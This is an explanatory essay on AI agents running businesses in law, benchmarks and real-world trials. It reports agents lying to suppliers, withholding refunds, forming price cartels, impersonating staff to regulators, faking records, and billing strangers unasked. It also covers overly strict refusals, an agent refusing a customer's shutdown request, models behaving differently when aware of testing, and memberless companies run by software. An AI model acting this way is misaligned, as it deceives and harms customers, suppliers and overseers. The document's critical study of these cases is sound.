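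Nouns was among the first DAOs to adopt the DUNA form. Uniswap's voters adopted it in September 2025 and set aside about $16.5 million of UNI for past taxes and legal defence. The DUNA gave the Uniswap DAO a legal person that could sign agreements such as the services contract with Uniswap Labs. Tennessee, Utah and the Marshall Islands have also passed DAO laws. A proposed nonprofit form in California failed in the legislature, according to the National Law Review.

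These laws mostly protect members from the liability that Lido's investors face. They do not make a DAO more independent of its founders, and registering makes it easier to find, tax and sue.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could control a company without any new law. His 2014 article *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* describes four steps:

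1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving the company with no members.

The company, not the program, would be the legal person, and its operating agreement would bind it to follow the program. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. In case a court disagrees, he suggests having two companies own each other, with the same program running both. Each would then have a member, and no human would own either.

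Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that the technique could work and considered it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism. Unlike a human criminal, a program can't be imprisoned, and the threat of losing its money may not deter it. A company would also let the program trade under a name without revealing what it was. LoPucki doubted that any government could stop this alone, because companies can move their registration to another state or country and governments compete for the fees.

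Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern's reading goes against what legislators intended. A judge could refuse to enforce the operating agreement, or a legislature could ban memberless companies with a short amendment. The amendment would work less well against two companies that own each other, since each formally has a member.

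There are practical obstacles too. US banks have to identify a person who controls each company that opens an account, and the tax authority asks for a human contact before it issues a tax number. A company that keeps all its money on a blockchain can do without a bank, but it still needs people or firms willing to trade with it. It could also pay someone to be its human representative, which would meet the formal requirements without giving that person real control.

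Later developments have partly supported LoPucki's concern about hidden controllers. A 2021 US law would have required most companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

State legislators have paid more attention to whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI, but these laws do not prevent Bayern's arrangement, because there the company is the legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025, House Bill 469, would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even that bill might allow a human manager who has promised to carry out a program's decisions. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, already requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an LLC need not have directors.

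## Simulations: AI agents running model businesses

Bayern's company with no members would have to do whatever its program decided, so its survival would depend on how well the program ran a business. Researchers have tested how well language models do this by putting them in charge of simulated businesses. In Vending-Bench 2 an AI agent runs a vending machine for a year, and in CEO-Bench an agent runs a software start-up for 500 days.

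### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. The agent pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait and switch, and others deliver late or go out of business. Unhappy customers demand refunds. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

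The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The leaderboard listed 63 models on 23 September 2026.

| Rank | Model | Average final balance | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
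| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead of about $4,300 is larger than its own spread and Opus 5's combined. The $245 gap between second and third place is too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

All ten leading models multiplied their starting money at least 14 times, but they could have earned much more. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra reached a quarter of that.

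### CEO-Bench

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, sets a harder task. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, add computing capacity and negotiate with large clients. If the company's cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on day 500.

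The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and 19 tables of company records, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. At the start of each week, the software erases the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent writes.

The figures reported in the press come from the first version of the study, published in June. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that three of 14 models ended their best run with more than $1 million, led by Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million. A fixed program that used no language model made $15.76 million, so four entrants in total kept their capital. One of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Claude Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that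 Fable 5 had refused.

A July revision of *CEO-Bench* (2026) tests 16 models and replaces these numbers with much lower ones.

| Entrant | Cash after best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 of 3 |
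| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 (bankrupt by day 59) | 3 of 3 |

The fixed rule now beats every model. Thirteen of the 16 models lost money even in their best run, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The ranking also uses each model's best of three runs, which overstates how well the leaders would do for an owner with only one company. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies, for example, failed around day 190.

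The rule's result is the same in both versions, but Opus 4.8's best run fell from $27.8 million to $2.4 million and GPT-5.5's fell from $21.3 million to $33,260. With three runs per model, the dollar amounts are a poor measure of a model's ability.

The researchers also estimate that a company could end with as much as $2.2 billion. They added up the revenue from all 26 customer groups at the highest prices those groups would pay, subtracted costs, and roughly halved the result to allow for delays and lost customers. Nobody has shown a strategy that comes close to this figure, so the rule's $15.76 million is a more useful benchmark.

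### Why the fixed rule matters

Under the rule, the business charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans. It sells to one customer group and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to the group. Once a week, it may move its computing capacity up or down one level to match recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all optional spending.

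This program had two advantages over the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated market the models faced, and reported the best one. They also gave it the most effective advertising channel, which the models had to discover. Its success shows that a simple plan could do well in this market, but not that anyone could have picked that plan in advance.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison between AI models and a fixed rule. Eight firms, each starting with $500,000 in cash, competed for the same customers over 500 simulated days. The researchers chose the rule using 75 simulated markets separate from the test. They then ran the test with eight models competing against one another, and again with the rule replacing each model in turn. Each firm's score was the value of its final cash and stock minus its starting value.

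| Manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,300 |
| Five other models | −$114,500 to −$434,880 |

Without the head start, the rule loses money and falls behind the best models, but it still beats five of the eight models. Yan and colleagues note that the comparison is still flawed because they tuned the rule in markets with nine firms and tested it in markets with eight, where competition may have been easier.

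A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, and its owner can read it before trusting it with money. It also can't drift from its plan or overreact to a bad week. An owner who hands decisions to an agent gives up those advantages, and in most of these tests the agent also got a worse result. Rules can fail when conditions go beyond what their designers planned for, as happened with MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020. Neither simulation tests that kind of shock, where an agent's judgement ought to be most valuable.

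### What separated good runs from bad ones

Much of the difficulty in CEO-Bench is that advertising and development cost money immediately but bring in revenue only weeks later. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. An agent that judged its strategy by the day 30 balance would have given up on it. Opus 4.7 behaved somewhat like such an agent, repeatedly deciding in its notes to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it survived to the end with 7% of its starting money.

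Even in a simulation shortened to 50 days, no model tested ended with more than it started with. But 50 days may be too short to earn back the early spending, so this result is weak evidence on whether models are better at short-term management.

The better agents also learned more about the businesses they ran. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent choosing at random would put 20% of its advertising spending there. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more than that share on the best channel, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 spent less. The two Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Targeting helps in the simulation because competitors copy general improvements more easily than targeted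 ones.

Exploration helped only if the agent kept it up. Opus 4.8 tried many approaches early and then became passive, while Fable 5 was still revising its plans late in the run. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million midway through its best run and then lost nearly all of it. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs found that the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices from suppliers. In CEO Arena, GPT-6 Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity, and Qwen wrote down in advance what would make it reverse a change in price or budget.

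These comparisons can't establish which habit produced the money, because strong and weak models differ in many ways at once. Some of the measures are also crude. One indicator of planning in CEO-Bench is how often the word "if" appears in an agent's notes.

Results depend partly on the software around the model. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, both popular tools for programmers, the agents took fewer steps per simulated day in CEO-Bench and did worse. Skill at one business also did not always carry over to another. Fable 5 has the best run of any model in CEO-Bench, but it averaged only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2, well outside the top ten.

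### Misconduct under profit goals

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to maximize profits and its bank balance, and state that "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance at the end". They also say the company will give no help, so the agent cannot consult anyone if it has doubts. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a Gay Pages SA news report on tests from that February, says the agent was told to do whatever it takes.

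In those tests, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Inc. reports that the model reconsidered a $3.50 refund in a year that it ended with about $8,017 in the bank. It also quotes Andon Labs' finding that the model lied to suppliers about exclusivity.

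Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, puts several agents' vending machines at the same location and lets the agents email each other. Opus 4.6 and a rival agent fixed the price of bottled water at $3. When another machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75%, though many human shopkeepers would consider that normal business.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer price cartels and no deception that the testers could find. Fable 5 then went back to the old tactics, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It invented a lower quote from a competing distributor to pressure a supplier, and it planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In Andon Labs' separate internal simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

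In a contest that summer between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026)). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one, and that Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Both of Opus 5's figures are hard to interpret, because a seller who breaks a price-fixing deal lowers prices for customers, and a low refund total reflects badly on Opus 5 only if customers were owed more.

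A clearer warning is that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products between the machines. List's conditions for responsibility require an agent to respond to its judgements about right and wrong, and Opus 5 did not keep to the judgement it had made.

It is uncertain whether misconduct increases earnings. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Fable 5 returned to deception and earned only about half as much as Opus 4.7. Price agreements and lies to suppliers could plausibly increase a year's earnings noticeably, but withheld refunds of a few dollars are too small to do so.

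### How far the results apply to real firms

The simulated markets are easier than real ones in some respects. Vending-Bench uses a language model to play suppliers. The Decoder reports that the Princeton team avoided this because such a supplier can reward an agent for promises no real business would believe. CEO-Bench instead calculates customers' reactions with formulas, but it has to reduce the whole product to a single quality number. It also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors.

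Scoring by final cash can produce companies that few owners would want. Opus 4.8's best run had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had none by day 420. Both models had collected the cash and let the business fail. That is reasonable in a test that counts nothing after day 500, so it doesn't show that the models would run down a company whose owner wanted it to last.

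A single firm's score also doesn't show how the other firms fared. Yan and colleagues measured this by replacing the fixed rule with a model and comparing the results of all eight firms. With GPT-6 Astra, the seven rivals together did about $350,000 better than with the rule. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they did about $221,000 worse, which was more than Sol's own gain of $132,000. Two managers that look almost equally good to their owners may therefore have opposite effects on a market. However, these averages cover only three simulated markets, and in one of them the eight firms did better overall with Sol than with the rule.

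The simulated agents face no lawsuits or regulators. CEO-Bench includes reputation, since unhappy customers deter new ones. Vending-Bench 2 doesn't list reputation among the factors that drive sales, so an agent that cheats a customer may lose nothing by it. The misconduct in Vending-Bench 2 is evidence of what models do when only profit counts, and it may not apply to a firm with an attentive owner.

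The agents may also have known they were in a simulation. Gay Pages SA reports, under the heading "AIs know what they are", that Andon Labs saw another reason for Opus 4.6's conduct besides its instructions. In *Reality*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, the company's founders discuss models' awareness of being tested. A model that thinks it is playing a game may cheat more freely than it would with a real customer, while one that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual.

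## Field experiments: businesses run by AI agents with real money

In field experiments, AI agents deal with real customers and bills. The longest-running ones are vending machines in offices, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, all set up by Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. In shorter trials, agents got a bank account and up to about three days to make money online. The vending machines eventually became profitable. The shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026, and every short trial ended in a loss.

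### Project Vend

In early 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius, with instructions to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees.

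The customers were real, but Andon's staff posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which employees began requesting after one of them asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

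On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing notes about an invented meeting in which the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. Nothing in the set-up stopped Claudius from recording invented events in the notes it relied on.

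### How the vending machines became profitable

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December 2025. By then the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money had become rare.

By then, newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5, had replaced the first one. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, track its customers and orders, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase.

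One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic commented that "bureaucracy matters". Part of the improvement came from restricting the agent's judgement with a rule written by people, even though that judgement is the main reason to put an agent in charge.

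An AI manager was less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, and points out that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, did better, probably because it had a separate job.

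The report can't show how much each change contributed, because the changes overlapped and the customers, who were employees, had also grown tired of haggling. Anthropic also doesn't give the cost of the models or of the staff time spent helping them.

The agents needed that help. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a human colleague had won the job. The project's overseers had to take back control. The employee swayed the result with only a false report of votes, whereas an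 attacker at Build Finance or Term had to own real votes to win.

### Vending machines outside Anthropic

Anthropic also lent Claudius to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the Journal's report that Claudius also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

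A later agent was harder to trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked an Andon agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But it lost track of several orders when many requests arrived together, and it recorded some items as bought that it had not bought. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived barely in time.

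One journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and Vendo refused. An agent probably should refuse such a request from a customer, who has no authority over it. The test does not show how Vendo would have responded to the same request from its owner.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive, told *Fortune* that he doubts people could run the original vending machine much better. Andon says that by the end of 2025 leading models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to a summary in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). The shop and the café have been harder to run, partly because they pay high rents and employ staff.

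### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Market opened in April 2026. Andon Labs committed to a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits. It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna runs on Claude, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. Another account also mentions Google models.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose two full-time workers. It also chose the goods, and a *New York Times* reporter found far too many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags (The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026)). In September SFGate's reporter still thought the stock looked like a random assortment of gifts. The reporter had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was standing at the counter.

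Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The shop instead lost around $13,000 early on, and by September its balance was down to $60,000. SFGate reports that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

The $40,000 fall is about $8,000 a month, close to the rent. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, sales have covered most of the other expenses charged to it. If Andon pays the rent separately, the shop is losing much more than the fall in the balance.

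Sales may also be a poor measure of Luna's ability. The lead shop worker told a reporter, "We're not pushing sales," and said the aim was to see what went right and wrong (Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026)). Publicity, by contrast, inflates sales. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, Luna accepted that some customers came only because of the AI and that this could not sustain a three-year lease.

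More serious complaints concern honesty and the treatment of staff. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about its own actions, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Software wrote that summary, so it is a weaker source than a reporter's visit.

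### Andon Café in Stockholm

The café's agent, Mona, went live on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026) and runs on Google's Gemini. Andon signed the lease and told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for food and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It hired two baristas after rejecting applicants it thought underqualified.

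In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers to give away free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both payments, they made up more than a quarter of it. A café without the publicity might not have attracted either customer.

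*Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, reported sales of more than $5,700 a few weeks after opening, with less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had been spent on one-time costs. Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit, which would explain most of the drop in funds if it came out of the budget.

Mona's worst mistakes were in ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours.

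Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to make expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. An Andon employee said the problem was that the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it loses track of old orders that no longer fit.

Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. It often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. Petersson says the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) is little help here, because its machine-written text mentions violations of labour rights but also states that no direct harm occurred.

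An economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A claimant would at least have an obvious company to pursue, Andon, because it signed the lease and put the agent in charge. In the Ooki DAO case, the regulator had no such company to sue after the founders handed over control.

### The people behind the agents

Petersson told *Fortune* that agents run these businesses without a single human decision-maker. People nevertheless do a good deal in all three.

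| | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Offices of Anthropic and other hosts | Leased by Andon | Leased by Andon |
| Physical work | Andon and Anthropic staff | Two workers whom Luna chose | Two baristas whom Mona chose |
| Money | A person checks each purchase | Luna has a company credit card | Mona orders from wholesalers |
| Known human interventions | Staff stopped an illegal contract and restored the chief executive | Clerks ignore some instructions | Baristas reject unusable plans and drop dishes when deliveries fail |

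In the San Francisco shop, Andon is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. In August, Luna dismissed one of them for being late, leaving the counter unattended and charging snacks to the shop's card. Only Andon could end the contract, even if Luna made the decision.

SFGate's reporter thought Luna needed people to rubber-stamp its decisions. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photographs for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he did not want to leave the shop floor. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

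These accounts are compatible with Petersson's if "decision-maker" means whoever normally chooses the stock and prices. The agents make many decisions themselves, but they are not independent of their owner. Clerks and baristas also supply much of the firm's practical sense, for example by noticing that a kitchen has no stove.

In September 2026, Andon began offering Pion, the platform on which it runs its businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list. Pion gives an agent email, a telephone, banking and a web browser. Andon wants more experiments than it could run alone. It admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to be in place first.

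### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon used Pion for a larger trial that began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. The models came up with the business ideas themselves, built websites and sold to real customers. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

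All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the losses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* with Faisal's revenue figures. Spending is the total loss plus revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $311 |

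新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) also gives 12 sales in total and $698 for Claude.

Astra came first because it spent the least, though an agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten it. Andon commented that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元 adds that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. Astra also read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away.

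Fable is the more interesting case for judging whether agents can run a business. It sold same-day printed funeral programmes and the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, and took in about 41 cents for each dollar it spent, compared with nine cents for Neon. All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales. With the same average revenue per sale and no extra costs, it would have taken in roughly $1,640, close to what it spent.

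The ranking depends heavily on individual businesses. The funeral programmes caused half of Fable's total loss, and one portrait business caused more than half of Astra's. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

The models treated rules differently. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date of birth because it would be "a false statement about identity". Astra refused to agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it asked people for help 21 times. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Neon completed tasks the other models sent to a person, so the businesses probably had some human help.

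### Bottleneck Labs' trials

Bottleneck Labs, another group that tests agents, set fewer limits. In July 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol 24 hours, $350, an unlocked computer and an iPhone app with 61 users. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent first made sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Websites' bot defences kept it from posting, and faulty logins kept it from advertising. To raise the user count, it paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, in a campaign that gave them an incentive to buy the product. It repeatedly emailed existing testers and changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free. The app gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck's headline gives a loss of $447, although the agent's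 cash fell by only $99.50.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial that gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." The agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of programmers' public code and sent them free reports until its email services blocked it. It then noticed that Stripe, a payment company, emails customers when a business issues them an invoice. Qwen sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report.

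The invoices came to $12,350. Grok sent another $81 for the same reason, bringing the total to $12,431. Grok had also collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from a technology forum and tried to sell them a rewritten CV. One of them complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Bottleneck's staff stopped the two agents and cancelled every invoice, but only after recipients had complained. Being able to switch off an agent is of limited use if its owner learns about the problem from the people it has already harmed.

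Most of the misconduct came from these two agents. Others did very little, and one, Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had sent so many emails in July, sent only 20 messages this time. When it got no reply, it tried other ways to find customers. The same model can evidently behave quite differently from one trial to the next.

### Reading the losses and the misconduct

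A loss after three days is weak evidence that a business will fail. New companies often lose money before they make any, as the best model's company did in CEO-Bench. The shop and the café have been running for longer, but one of each is too few to determine whether poor results come from the manager or the location.

Bottleneck's two prompts also encouraged haste. Both end by demanding immediate results, and neither mentions the law or other people's interests. Andon banned unsolicited messages in its December trial, and the published accounts report no mass emailing there, though its newer models may be part of the reason. But nobody asked Qwen to bill strangers, and most human employees would not need a rule against it.

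The commercial results look worse once model costs are included. Bottleneck paid about $2,800 for its seven agents' model use, or $400 per agent, which was more than the $300 each agent had to invest. If Andon's businesses cost a similar amount to run for 77 hours, their true losses were more than double the reported ones. However, model costs have been falling quickly, and an established business would need less model use per sale than a new one.

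The experimenters have commercial interests too. Anthropic sells Claude, and Andon earns money by testing AI companies' models and now offers Pion. The bias could run either way, because failures help sell testing and successes help sell the platform. Andon and Anthropic have published many embarrassing details, and Bottleneck has released full records of its agents' actions. Independent reporters who visited the San Francisco shop also saw the odd stock and the lack of customers. The favourable claims most need outside checking, above all the claim that the vending machines are profitable.

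Some faults recur in models from different companies. Claudius, which runs on Anthropic's models, and Mona, which runs on Google's, both lost track of facts about their own businesses, and Vendo recorded purchases it had not made. Mona wrote to officials in other people's names, Neon invented dates of birth, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid for users in order to improve its figures. A single bad prompt can't explain all these faults, because the businesses used different tools and their owners gave different instructions.

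The vending machines show that some of these faults are manageable. They sold a small range of goods to people who worked in the same building, and humans delivered the goods and checked the purchases. Petersson says the agents do better in simpler operations. He estimates that AI could run a vending business now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. Results from the shop and the café so far give little support for that schedule, although Andon says both have improved noticeably with each better model.

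None of these experiments included a human manager with the same budget, premises and deadline, so nobody can tell how much of the $40,000 was due to Luna's mistakes and how much to opening a gift shop where the rent is $7,500 a month.

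## Surveys of AI agents working inside blockchain organizations

A blockchain wallet doesn't require a bank or a legal name, so an AI agent can use one as easily as a person can. Developers have built agents that trade tokens, pay other agents, summarize proposals for a DAO's voters or vote as delegates. By September 2026, people had registered more than 500,000 agents on blockchains. In the most detailed count, only about 7% of agents listed a service that anyone could use. Very few agents have taken part in running a DAO. The best-documented AI voters, in Arbitrum's DAO, relied on votes that the DAO lent them for one year and did not lend again.

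### Projects that sell agent tokens

For the 2026 revision of *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled a sample of 979 traded tokens from projects connected with AI agents. They also retrospectively tracked the 275 tokens that were trading in April 2025.

| | 6 April 2025 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sample | 275 | 979 |
| Value of the median token | $5.2 million | $234,397 |
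| Total value of the original 275 | $18.05 billion | $11.48 billion |

Part of the growth in numbers comes from a wider search in 2026. The fall in value is a fairer comparison, because it follows the same tokens. Of the original 275 tokens, 195 still traded, and lower prices for those 195 caused almost all the loss.

Token values are weak evidence about agents. Three quarters of the value is in infrastructure, such as blockchains and computing networks that agents may use but that also serve other customers. Among 364 projects with both a token and public code, only a third had both a token worth over $1 million and code updated in the past 180 days. Another 266 projects had recent updates but no token, so counting tokens misses some of the work.

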